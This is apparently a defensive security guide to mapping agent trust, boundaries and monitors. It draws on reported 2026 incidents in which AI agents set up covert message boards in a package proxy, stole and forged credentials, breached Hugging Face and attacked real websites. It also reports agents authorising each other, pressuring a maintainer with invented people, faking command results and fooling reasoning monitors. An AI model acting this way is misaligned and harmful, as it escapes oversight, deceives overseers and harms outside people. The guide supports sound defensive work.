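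Training rewarded the agent for finishing the task, which would have made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased over part of a training run that contributed to the main model in the break-in.

None of the four browser choices would have prevented this. The agent didn't need anyone's web account, and a browser with root privileges would have given it the same control even with an empty profile. Limits on which origins the agent could visit apply to websites, so they would have left the browser's rights over local files in place.

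A browser therefore needs two sets of arrows on the map, one to the accounts its cookies open and one to whatever it can change through the operating-system account it runs under. On Maria's laptop, the browser normally runs under her own account, so it can change her documents and the project folder. Acme could reduce both sets by running the agent's browser in its own virtual machine, under an account without administrator rights and with none of Maria's files mounted.

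## Data stores, logs and monitors

On the bug-fixing map, only the sandbox writes to the log store and only the monitor reads from it. Real data stores usually have several writers and several readers, and few companies keep a list of either. A store's entry on the map should list every person or system that can write to it or may later read it. If two agents can both read from and write to a store, it is a channel between them, regardless of its intended purpose.

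If Acme ran several agents, its stores might look like this:

| Store | Who can write to it | Who reads it later | Connection that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package cache | Every sandbox whose requests affect what it keeps | Every machine that installs packages | One sandbox to another |
| Shared memory | Every session that saves notes | Later sessions, perhaps for other users | Maria's session to Tom's |
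| Document index | Anyone whose files it covers | Every agent that searches it | A file's author to an agent the author has never used |
| Source repository | Staff, and agents with a token | The build runner, and agents that read the code | One coding agent to the next |
| Log store | Any program whose activity it records | The monitor, and anyone investigating a fault | The agent to whoever reads the logs |

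A document index is a database that an agent searches for passages relevant to its task. Ji and colleagues treat an agent's memory as a specialised document index, since both supply the model with previously stored text.

A map of what can write to a log can easily miss agents that only send requests, because the log may record those requests. Fortune (2026) describes agents that requested a single news address at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. The requests contained one user's access key and queries about FBI crime data, and ended up in a log that anyone could see. The agents could write to this log by requesting a page, without permission to edit the university's site.

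### The message board in OpenAI's package proxy

The "post" rule from the take-grant model is enough to find such channels. Under this rule, $x$ can get information from $z$ if $z$ writes to $y$ and $x$ reads $y$. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) gives the example of two users, Baker and Charlie, who have private files and a shared mailbox. Charlie copies a private file into the mailbox, and Baker reads the copy without ever getting permission to read the original.

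OpenAI's intended diagram had no arrows between different agents' sandboxes, but this rule adds them. Let $z$ be one sandbox, $y$ the package proxy's store and $x$ another sandbox. Both sandboxes could write to the store and read from it, so information could pass in either direction. A single store shared by $n$ sandboxes creates $n(n-1)$ possible one-way connections. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the store to communicate in July, which gives about 1.4 million possible connections.

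Agents wrote their first known file to the proxy on April 20, 2026. The first message followed on May 12, when an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't download. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in the proxy: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents probing the proxy began to find notes like this, and over time they added their own. By late June, agents on unrelated cybersecurity tests were using the proxy to share commands, results and credentials.

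OpenAI rebuilt the proxy in early July, which wiped the board as a side effect. Both conditions of the rule still held after the repairs, because a sandbox could make the proxy store something that other sandboxes could read. On July 8, agents started a new board that used folder names as messages. According to Wijk and colleagues, this took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, and the proxy's software isn't explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. Over 50 agents joined within a few hours. By the end of July 13, agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

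Training was another reason for the return. The research model behind most of the activity had been in training while the first board existed, and OpenAI found that this had reinforced the use of improvised channels. Wiping the store could not undo that. Sahoo and Shenk distinguish between detecting a violation, correcting it and keeping it corrected. The rebuild corrected the violation, but the correction lasted less than three days.

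On July 20, responders disabled 311 repositories within the proxy that agents had used for messages. A more lasting fix is to give each run its own copy of the cache, so that no sandbox can read what another has written. This removes all $n(n-1)$ connections through the cache, but it means downloading the same packages many times. A shared store that only staff can fill avoids the extra downloads, but agents could still use it to pass messages if their requests leave a record that other agents can read.

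Neither fix helps if agents can write to public websites. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes a separate group of agents that had web access for what seems to have been a research test. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents posted 18,000 messages on one German wiki over six weeks, under 3,700 names they gave themselves. TechSpot reports that OpenAI regards this activity as separate from the July break-in.

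Agents can also pass information to each other through public code repositories. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in which one agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. If an agent can post to a public site, its map needs an arrow from that site to every other agent that can read it.

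### When a note becomes an instruction or a credential

The effect of a stored item depends on who or what reads it. It is data to a reader that only takes it into account, an instruction to a reader that follows it, and a credential to a service that accepts it as proof of identity. One line of text can be all three. Suppose a customer writes to Acme, "Use this key to reset my account", and pastes in a working key. Maria would read the message as evidence that the customer is careless with keys. An agent that finds it in the document index might carry out the reset, and the account service would accept the key from anyone.

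Ji and colleagues tested this with an agent that controls a smart home and can read messages left by guests. The owner asked the agent to read the messages, and one contained an instruction to open the front door. The attack remained practical even against a system trained to resist planted instructions.

Agents can also take instructions from each other. During the July break-in, one agent planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused when it recognized that this was unauthorized. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and continued, although the other agent had no authority to give it. Some agents refused to take part after reading the board, so a message's effect varied between runs. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, which could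 explain why many followed requests from agents they didn't know. Anyone mapping a system should assume that any agent may follow what it reads, and show what the agent could then do.

Credentials need more care, because Bishop and Snyder's model relies on a distinction between reading information and gaining authority, and reading a credential can do both. Baker can read a copy of Charlie's file without gaining any authority over the original. But if the file contains a token that works for anyone who copies it, Baker also gains the token's authority. In July, the agent that found Hugging Face users' credentials posted them on the board, where any other agent could copy them. Another agent took a production credential from the board and used it to read protected rows of a dataset.

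The most serious case involved a key that agents had left behind. On July 13, agents stole the key that OpenAI's proxy used to sign administrators' credentials. On July 19, agents in a separate run found signing-key material in parts of the cache that anyone could read without logging in. They also found what they needed to decrypt it, and code for forging credentials. OpenAI reports that they used this material to make a new administrator's credential, which the proxy accepted. The agents in this second run used a different model from the one behind most of the break-in.

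The post rule applies even when the writer and the reader are active at different times. Ending a run stops the agent but leaves everything it has stored, so the map needs an arrow from each store to future runs as well as current ones. If Acme finds a key in a cache, it has to delete the file, replace the key and make the service reject anything signed with the old one, because an earlier reader may have a copy.

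### What to record about a monitor

A monitor depends on data stores too, and its entry on the map should answer six questions. For the bug-fixing map, the answers might be these:

| Question | Bug-fixing monitor |
|---|---|
| What does it see? | Commands and connections in the sandbox |
| What does it miss? | The browser, the source repository and the build runner |
| Which identity does it run as? | A service account that can only read the log store |
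| Who can change its inputs? | The sandbox, which writes the logs, and the log store's administrators |
| Who receives the alarm? | The engineer on call |
| Who can stop the agent? | Nobody yet |

Neither of the agent's two routes to production passes through the sandbox, so the monitor would miss both. Acme would also need records from the code-hosting service and the browser, however detailed the sandbox's logs were.

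OpenAI had a similar gap. It already used programs to scan a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts, for signs of misconduct. These programs covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but OpenAI did not run them on the July tests. AISI's general security monitoring covered its own test, but no monitor checked the evaluation as it ran. The agents' unsanctioned actions began on July 25, and the alarm came on July 28.

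Whoever controls a monitor's identity may be able to interfere with the monitor. On July 19, agents read 956 secrets in an OpenAI store, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report any use of those credentials. Even so, a map should have an arrow from that store to the monitor, and a company should keep a monitor's credentials where the monitored systems can't reach them.

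The evidence on who could change the records is mixed. Wijk and colleagues found false command results in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though all of these cases were small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. The two statements may concern different copies of the records, so a map should show each copy separately, along with who can write to it. The safest copy is made by a system outside the agent's runtime, and the agent cannot edit it.

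The last row of the table is the easiest to fix. The original map has no arrows leading out of the monitor, so an alarm couldn't stop anything. Acme should add an arrow from the monitor to the engineer on call, and arrows from the engineer to the controls that shut down the sandbox, revoke the repository token and end the browser's sessions. If the engineer can only shut down the sandbox, the agent may still be able to reach production.

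### Three alarms at OpenAI

OpenAI's monitoring raised three alarms about the agents' activity before the company stopped the tests for good.

| Alarm | What set it off | What responders found | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A scan of network ports in the research environment | A cybersecurity test was using the proxy as a message board and a route to other machines | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
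| July 5 | Trouble with the proxy, which had gone down the night before | Someone had administrator-level control of the proxy | Take it offline, revoke agents' credentials and rebuild; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual requests by identities associated with the proxy | A cybersecurity test was responsible, and the next day they linked it to Hugging Face | Stop the active tests and block new ones |

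On June 27, the monitor alerted responders, who identified both the message board and the route through the proxy. Agents had obtained an administrator's credential for the proxy the day before. The test continued because the people on call didn't think these findings justified stopping it. More detailed logs might have changed their minds.

On July 5, responders acted quickly but missed part of the problem, because the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or realize why it mattered. An internal team had seen agents using the board in late May, and the June responders had found it too, but this knowledge had not reached the people deciding what to repair. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI cleared the original board without detecting it, which is not quite right given these earlier findings. Records of earlier alarms are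 also a data store, so a map should show who reads them before approving a restart.

The July 19 alarm came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read the 956 secrets (14:43), took control of a host machine (15:59) and created an administrator account on the proxy (16:48). Stopping the tests as soon as the alarm came would have prevented much of this.

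AISI's delay was in detection. Its agents had been misbehaving for up to three days before the alarm, but staff began reviewing their activity within minutes of it and ended every run within an hour. Seeing an action, understanding it and stopping it depend on separate connections, and any of them can fail while the others work.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its chain-of-thought monitors flag worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, the staff paged may end the experiment, and they are expected to pause it if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If staff had followed that timetable after the July 19 alarm, they would have paused the experiment by 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI is also building tools to halt categories of tests at once and to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

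### The estimate of an earlier warning

OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That timing is plausible because about 60 hours passed between the start of the second message board, at 16:01 UTC on July 8, and the first confirmed leak of secrets from a Hugging Face worker, at 04:38 on July 11. During that time, the agents openly discussed what they were doing in their reasoning.

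But the estimate comes from a retrospective test, in which OpenAI ran its own monitors on records of an incident it had already studied. For its wider review of past runs, OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at finding the kinds of behaviour involved. A monitor adjusted in this way should do well on the same incident but could do worse on a new one. Wijk and colleagues provide no independent check, because their investigation did not cover how well safeguards worked.

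The estimate also lacks a false-alarm rate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so even one false alarm per hundred agents would have paged the security team hundreds of times, and the team might have missed the important page. The estimate also doesn't cover how the team would have responded to that page. Better evidence would come from staging kinds of misconduct that the monitor's designers haven't seen, during ordinary work, and measuring how long it takes someone to stop the agent.

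## Boundaries and the assumptions that rest on them

Even a monitor that works perfectly leaves the agent free to act until somebody responds. Only a boundary refuses the action, and Acme can recognise a boundary by naming a request it would refuse. "The firewall refuses any connection from the package proxy to an address other than two registries" describes a boundary, and Acme can check it by attempting such a connection. "The sandbox is isolated" doesn't, because it leaves unclear which requests the sandbox would refuse.

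Suppose Acme's security plan says that the bug-fixing agent doesn't use the internet from its sandbox. Any of these could be behind that sentence:

| What Acme has | Example | What happens if the agent tries anyway |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction | The prompt tells the agent not to use the internet | The connection opens |
| A description | The prompt tells the agent that it has no internet access | The connection opens, and the agent may think the site is fake |
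| A convention | Acme's developers always get packages through the proxy | The connection opens |
| A default setting | The package manager's settings give the proxy's address | The connection opens once the agent edits the settings or uses another program |
| A monitor | A program reports outside connections | The connection opens, and someone gets an alert |
| A boundary | A firewall drops all traffic to outside addresses | The connection fails |

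Default settings are the hardest to classify. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. That default is a boundary as long as agents can't change the firewall's settings. The package manager's default isn't a boundary, because the agent can edit the file that sets it.

### Anderson's three requirements

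In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and needed to stop a malicious user with a valid login from reading everyone else's files. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

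1. Programs can't tamper with it.
2. The system invokes it every time.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, which mostly ran with the hardware's memory check switched off, so the system didn't always invoke the check. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Testers had also broken into it several times.

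The same requirements give clear results for three things that companies now rely on to restrain agents.

| | Always invoked? | Tamper-proof? | Small enough to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | No. Nothing forces the model to apply it before each action | No. Other text can outweigh it | No. The text is short, but a huge model interprets it |
| Firewall rule | Yes, for traffic that passes through the firewall | Yes, if the agent can't reach the firewall's settings | The rule is, but the firewall's software may not be |
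| Human approver | Yes, if something holds the action until the person answers | No. The agent can mislead the person | No |

The human approver consists of a gate, such as the GitHub setting that holds a release until a reviewer approves it, and the reviewer's judgment. The gate can meet all three requirements, but it only blocks releases that nobody has approved, so a bad release can still pass if a reviewer approves it. Acme should therefore write down "no unreviewed release" as its assumption, because no boundary enforces "no harmful release".

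Anderson's mechanism also depends on the system identifying each user correctly, which doesn't happen when an agent works in Maria's logged-in session.

### Anthropic's simulated internet

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret text. An outside company, Irregular, built some of these exercises. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left them with internet access, and neither company knew.

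After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have got online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which models broke into the systems of real organisations. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January 2026. The first review had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as severe.

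None of the models had to get past a boundary to reach the internet. In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, attacked the real company instead and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

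The false description also made matters worse, because models that had been told there was no internet could explain away signs that the systems they encountered were real. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

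Newer models behave better, but not well enough to replace a boundary. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Before doing so, the newer models always stated correctly that the environment was simulated, so their rate on real systems could be lower.

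Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off as intended. It admits that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It now asks its testing partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation, which is the only way to show whether a boundary exists. It also asks them to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). The new wording is easy to adopt and probably helps, since Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

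### Open internet access at AISI

In its July test, AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and relied on them to stay on the task. It didn't tell them to leave outside systems and people alone, because it hadn't been clear with earlier models that such instructions were necessary. AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. The breakdown by model comes from AISI and from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

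| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The project required a maintainer's approval, so the agent invented people to vouch for the change and pressed a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The approval requirement worked, but it also depended on the maintainer's good judgment. AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment. The agent briefly had access to that environment, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) describes.

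In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. A plan that depends on an agent knowing where the limits are can therefore fail even when the agent knows.

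AISI had made two assumptions about this test. The first was that agents couldn't get into its other systems. Virtual machines enforced this, and no agent tried to break out of them. The second was that agents would stay on the task, but no boundary enforced this. AISI had accepted the risk that they wouldn't with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

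### The assumption register

An assumption register is a table that makes such gaps visible. It has a row for each safety assumption and a column for the boundary that enforces it. The other columns record who can change the boundary, what would make it fail, when someone last tested it and which monitor would notice a failure. Suppose Acme has adopted a firewall for its package proxy, required approval for releases, and given the agent a separate browser. Four rows of its register might look like this:

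| Assumption | Boundary | Who can change it | What would make it fail | Last test | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sandbox can fetch packages and nothing else | A firewall refuses all outside traffic except to two registries | Network administrators | A flaw in the firewall; a registry that accepts uploads from strangers | November 30: refused a connection to an unlisted site | Alert on refused connections |
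| No release goes out without review | GitHub holds the release job until a colleague approves it, and the cloud provider refuses any other job | Repository and cloud administrators | An old cloud key; a reviewer's account that the agent can use | November 30: held an unapproved release. Old keys not tested | Daily comparison of releases with approvals |
| The agent can't use staff accounts | The login service refuses anyone without a password and a hardware key | Login service administrators | A staff member who logs in to the agent's browser | Never | Alert on staff logins from the agent's machine |
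| The agent can't alter the logs | The log store accepts new entries from the sandbox and refuses edits and deletions | Log store administrators | A leaked administrator's credential | November 12: refused a deletion | Hourly comparison with a second copy |

"Never" is the most useful entry in the table because it shows what Acme should test next. A proper test attempts something the boundary should block. For example, Acme could open the expenses site in the agent's browser and confirm that the login service asks for a hardware key.

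Every administrator in the third column has an account, and if the agent can reach that account, it can remove the boundary. Acme should therefore run the reach calculation for each of these accounts.

The exact wording of an assumption matters too. The log store's boundary stops the agent from changing old entries, but the sandbox could still write false ones, so an assumption that "the logs are accurate" would need its own row and a different boundary.

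Anthropic's row for its tests would have listed "the environment has no internet access" as the assumption and "Irregular's configuration" as the boundary, with the last-test column empty. AISI's row would have listed the assumption "agents stay on the task" with no boundary.

### Counting unknown flaws

The register lists what could make each boundary fail, but nobody can list flaws that nobody has found. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, in *k-Zero Day Safety* (2014), count them instead. A zero-day flaw is one that the software's makers don't yet know about. The measure $k$ is the smallest number of different zero-day flaws that an attacker would need to reach a given target:

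$$k(a) = \min_{q \in \text{seq}(a)} d(q)$$

Here $\text{seq}(a)$ is the set of routes to the target $a$, and $d(q)$ is the number of distinct unknown flaws that route $q$ requires. $k$ is 0 if the attacker can reach $a$ using only open connections and known flaws, and infinite if there is no route.

In one of the paper's examples, a company has two machines that run the same remote-login program. An outsider can contact machine 1 but not machine 2. With one unknown flaw in the login program, the outsider can take over machine 1 and, from there, machine 2, so $k$ is 1. If the company adds a rule that blocks outsiders from the login program on machine 1, every route needs two different flaws, and $k$ rises to 2. Both versions would have appeared secure in an ordinary scan for known flaws.

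Now suppose a sandbox's only exit is one package proxy, and the target is any website that isn't a package registry. An agent could exploit a flaw in the proxy to use the proxy's internet access, or exploit a flaw in the network control that confines the sandbox to the proxy and connect directly. Each route takes one flaw, so $k$ is 1. A firewall further out can raise $k$ only if it covers both routes.

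| Arrangement | Flaws needed through the proxy | Flaws needed around the proxy | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proxy, no outer firewall | 1 (proxy) | 1 (sandbox control) | 1 |
| Outer firewall on the proxy's traffic only | 2 (proxy, firewall) | 1 (sandbox control) | 1 |
| Independent outer firewall on all traffic | 2 (proxy, firewall) | 2 (sandbox control, firewall) | 2 |
| The same, but one service runs the sandbox control and the firewall | 2 (proxy, service) | 1 (service) | 1 |

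OpenAI's agents needed one flaw in one proxy to get online on July 9. For Anthropic's and AISI's agents, $k$ was 0.

### Two boundaries that count as one

In the last row of the table, Acme has two sets of firewall rules but a single network service that applies both. A flaw in that service opens both, so the second set adds nothing to $k$. Wang and colleagues count two break-ins as one when both use the same flaw. They also count two as one when a program is so poorly isolated that taking it over gives the attacker control of its machine. If Acme installed the outer firewall on the proxy's machine and ran the proxy with administrator rights, an agent that took over the proxy could switch the firewall off.

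Two boundaries can share an administrator's password as well as a flaw. If the agent finds that password in a settings file, it can cross both boundaries without exploiting any flaw, so $k$ drops to 0.

Organisations can share a boundary without noticing. According to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*, OpenAI's models also got onto the internet through a misconfiguration in Irregular's test environment and exploited a real website. Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents at other AI companies in the same environment, so companies that each believed their environment was sealed were relying on the same configuration. CyberScoop dates OpenAI's incident to July 29, which would be two days after Anthropic notified Irregular of its own.

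Monitors can lack independence in the same way. Anthropic ran new monitors that read a model's reasoning on the records of three of its incidents. They missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated.

Adding equipment can even reduce $k$. In another example from Wang and colleagues, an attacker needs two unknown flaws to reach an important server, and the company wants to add a backup. Depending on where the company puts the backup, $k$ stays at 2, rises to 3 or falls to 1. It falls when the backup is easier to reach than the original and connects directly to it, since an attacker can then go through the backup.

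### When flaws are cheap to find

The case for $k$ assumes that unknown flaws are scarce. If an attacker has a small chance of holding any one of them, the chance of holding several at once is much smaller. Capable agents weaken this argument because they can look for flaws themselves and try thousands of times. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance per run of finding a usable flaw in any given boundary, and the chances are independent. In 10,000 runs, about 100 would get past one boundary and about 1 would get past two. If the chance rises to 10%, about 100 runs would get past two boundaries, so two would give only as much protection as one did before.

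Even this is optimistic, because the runs may not be independent. Once one agent has found a flaw and left a note about it, any agent that reads the note also knows the flaw, so $k$ falls by one for all of them. A high $k$ wasn't safe before AI agents either. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked industrial equipment, used four zero-day flaws.

So the objection is right that a $k$ of 2 doesn't make a system safe. Wang and colleagues note that a larger $k$ is needed when more unknown flaws are available, and that their measure treats all flaws as equally likely. The measure is still useful for comparing designs. Moving the outer firewall so that it covers all traffic is an improvement however good the agents are. The second row of the table shows how easily Acme could pay for a firewall and gain nothing.

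The case for removing connections is also stronger when flaws are easy to find. Wang and colleagues consider an infinite $k$ to be of little practical value, since a company can't cut its important servers off from every network. But an agent can still do most of its work in a sandbox with an offline package store and no other exit, where there is no route for a flaw to open.

The count is only as accurate as the map it is based on. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues point out in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the original method assumes a complete attack graph. On a diagram of Irregular's environment as Anthropic understood it, $k$ would have been at least 1. Calculating the exact value of $k$ is intractable in general for large networks, but a computer can quickly check whether it reaches a small fixed number such as 2. On a map the size of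 Acme's, a person can do it by hand.

### From the register to an assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument for a stated claim about a system, with evidence for each step. Engineers use them for aircraft, railways and other systems where failure could kill people. Anderson similarly asked for a proof that a computer's design is secure, followed by a demonstration that the machine matches the design.

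The register supplies much of the evidence for the argument, and writing the argument shows which rows are missing from the register. For example, if Acme wants to claim that the agent can't send the company's code to outsiders, the argument has to cover every route by which the code could leave.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox can't send code out | The register's row on packages | The agent could upload the code to a registry as a package |
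| The browser can't send code out | None | The agent has its own account on the public bug tracker and can post there |
| The build runner can't send code out | None | The agent chooses the commands that test its branch, and no row covers the runner's network access |

This claim would be false even if every boundary in the register worked perfectly. Acme can add boundaries or make a narrower claim, such as "no release goes out without review". The register's second row supports the narrower claim, except that nobody has tested the old cloud keys.

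Anderson argues that when a team of testers can't break into a system, the only safe conclusion is that its security is unknown, because the result depends so heavily on who was on the team. The test on November 30 proves only that Acme's firewall refused one connection. Acme learns more by reading the firewall's full list of permitted addresses. It can do this because the list is short, which is the practical value of Anderson's third requirement.

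Outside reviewers of an assurance case can check only what their access allows. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's written argument about its models' risks in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working solely from the company's internal report. Reviewers in that position can judge whether the conclusion follows from the stated evidence, but they can't find an open network connection that the company doesn't know about. For its investigation of the four incidents, METR has an agreement that gives it access to the run records and to Anthropic's staff.

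## Drawing the map and keeping it current

The register and the count of unknown flaws both depend on somebody having drawn the right arrows. Acme could draw the map for its bug-fixing agent in eight steps:

1. Choose one agent and write down the harms that matter most.
2. List the agent's parts: its identities, credentials, tools, runtimes, data stores and monitors.
3. For each part, find out what that part can itself reach.
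4. Label every connection with its type, the credential it uses and the boundary on it.
5. Calculate the agent's reach.
6. Mark every route that ends in one of the harms.
7. Cut each marked route or accept it.
8. Record the accepted routes, each with a name, a reason and a date for looking at it again.

A program can do the fifth step almost instantly, using the round-by-round method that found 11 parts within the agent's reach. The third step takes the most work because it means looking for connections that nobody has listed.

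### Starting from a harm

Suppose Acme's worst fear is that a stranger gets hold of its customers' records. None of the 13 parts on the bug-fixing map is a store of customer records, so Acme has to ask where they are. The live service keeps them in a database. An engineer then remembers that the tests use a copy of that database, because invented invoices never reproduced the crashes that customers reported. The build runner has the password for the copy. Acme adds both databases to the map and finds a route that avoids production:

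agent → repository token → source repository → build runner → test copy

Approval for releases doesn't affect this route, since the tests run before anyone approves a release. The agent chooses the commands that test its branch and can read their output. It also has an account on the public bug tracker, so the records could get out of the company.

With labels, the connections on and around this route might look like this:

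| Connection | Type | Credential | Boundary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to source repository | Writes code | Repository token | The code host refuses changes outside the agent's branches | Tested |
| Source repository to build runner | Runs code | None | None | Observed in build logs |
| Build runner to test copy | Reads data | Database password in the pipeline's settings | None | Read from the settings |
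| Build runner to agent | Returns test output | Repository token | None | Observed in build logs |
| Agent to bug tracker | Publishes text | The agent's own account | None | Tested |

Acme can cut this route by replacing the real names, addresses and amounts in the copy with invented ones, while keeping empty fields empty. A customer record with no address would still crash the invoice page, but the agent would find no real customer details in the copy to leak.

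Acme should accept the last connection in the table, because the agent has to answer bug reports. Acme might record that the head of engineering accepted it on December 1, and that the company will reconsider if the agent gains access to customer data. This entry doesn't belong in the assumption register, because readers expect every row there to describe a boundary, and nothing stops the agent from posting.

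Two case studies in the car industry support starting from the worst harms. They compared STRIDE, Microsoft's widely used method for finding threats, with eSTRIDE, a variant that steers analysts towards the most serious risks. In the first case, according to *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), the STRIDE team documented 27 threats, 4 of them high-priority, while the eSTRIDE team documented 13, 8 of them high-priority. About half of the STRIDE team's threats were too vague to rate, so a few of those may also have been serious. After the second case, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues concluded in a later paper, also titled *Finding security threats that matter*, that the two methods produce threats at the same rate but that eSTRIDE finds twice as many high-priority ones. With so few teams, the difference could still come from the people rather than the method.

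### When to stop, and what to merge

If Acme followed every connection, the map would grow far beyond its own systems. Acme can stop at a boundary it has tested, since the agent can't get past it unless it fails. It can also stop where its control ends, drawing each vendor as a single box and the public internet as another.

Even then, a company with hundreds of machines will have an unreadable diagram unless it merges some boxes. Merging is safe if the merged box keeps every arrow that any of its members had. The calculation may then overstate the agent's reach but won't understate it. If a merged box is on a route to one of the harms, Acme can split it to see whether the route is real. Three boxes might be enough for the 40 applications behind the login service: one for applications that can change the live service, one for those that hold customer records, and one for the rest.

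Merging several members into one box hides any connections between them. If OpenAI had drawn all its sandboxes as one box, the drawing would have looked the same with or without the message board that linked them. A merged box therefore needs a note saying whether its members can affect one another, and through what.

### What other diagrams draw

Many security teams could start from a diagram they already have, usually a data-flow diagram. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026), a paper on internet-connected devices, lists its four elements: processes, data stores, external entities (such as customers, or code outside the company's control) and the data flows between them. Teams usually draw this diagram early in a project, so it exposes design problems better than coding mistakes. Security analysts add trust boundaries, which *A replication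 of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) describes as separating elements by privilege level.

STRIDE takes its name from six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst goes through the diagram and considers the threats that apply to each element. For example, a customer is open to spoofing and repudiation, and a process is open to all six.

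These questions can reveal problems that a trust map doesn't. The map shows that the sandbox can write to the log store. Asking about denial of service might reveal that the agent could also fill the log store until it stops accepting entries, which would leave the monitor with nothing to read.

A standard data-flow diagram has no symbol for a credential. Its trust boundaries are also weaker than those on a trust map, because an analyst can draw one wherever privilege changes, even if nothing there would block a request. *Security Threat Modeling* (Sion, Yskout and colleagues, 2020) concluded that the meanings of such diagrams "are not sufficiently rich" to express everything a security analysis needs. ThreatModeler, a company with its own interest in the subject, quotes the passage.

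Newer guides deal with agents specifically. *Agentic AI* (2025), from OWASP, a foundation that publishes free security guides, diagrams an application, the agent inside it, one or more models, the services they call, and supporting stores such as long-term memory. It then describes 17 threats, including memory poisoning, tool misuse and attacks that overwhelm the people who approve an agent's actions. It leaves general software threats to other OWASP guides.

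The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has a method called MAESTRO that divides an agent system into layers. OWASP describes it as an extension of STRIDE that also covers ordinary software and machine-learning threats, but warns that such methods can put newcomers off. Layers are a good way to check that a team hasn't forgotten a whole area, such as infrastructure, but the team still has to trace the routes between layers.

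| Approach | What it draws | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
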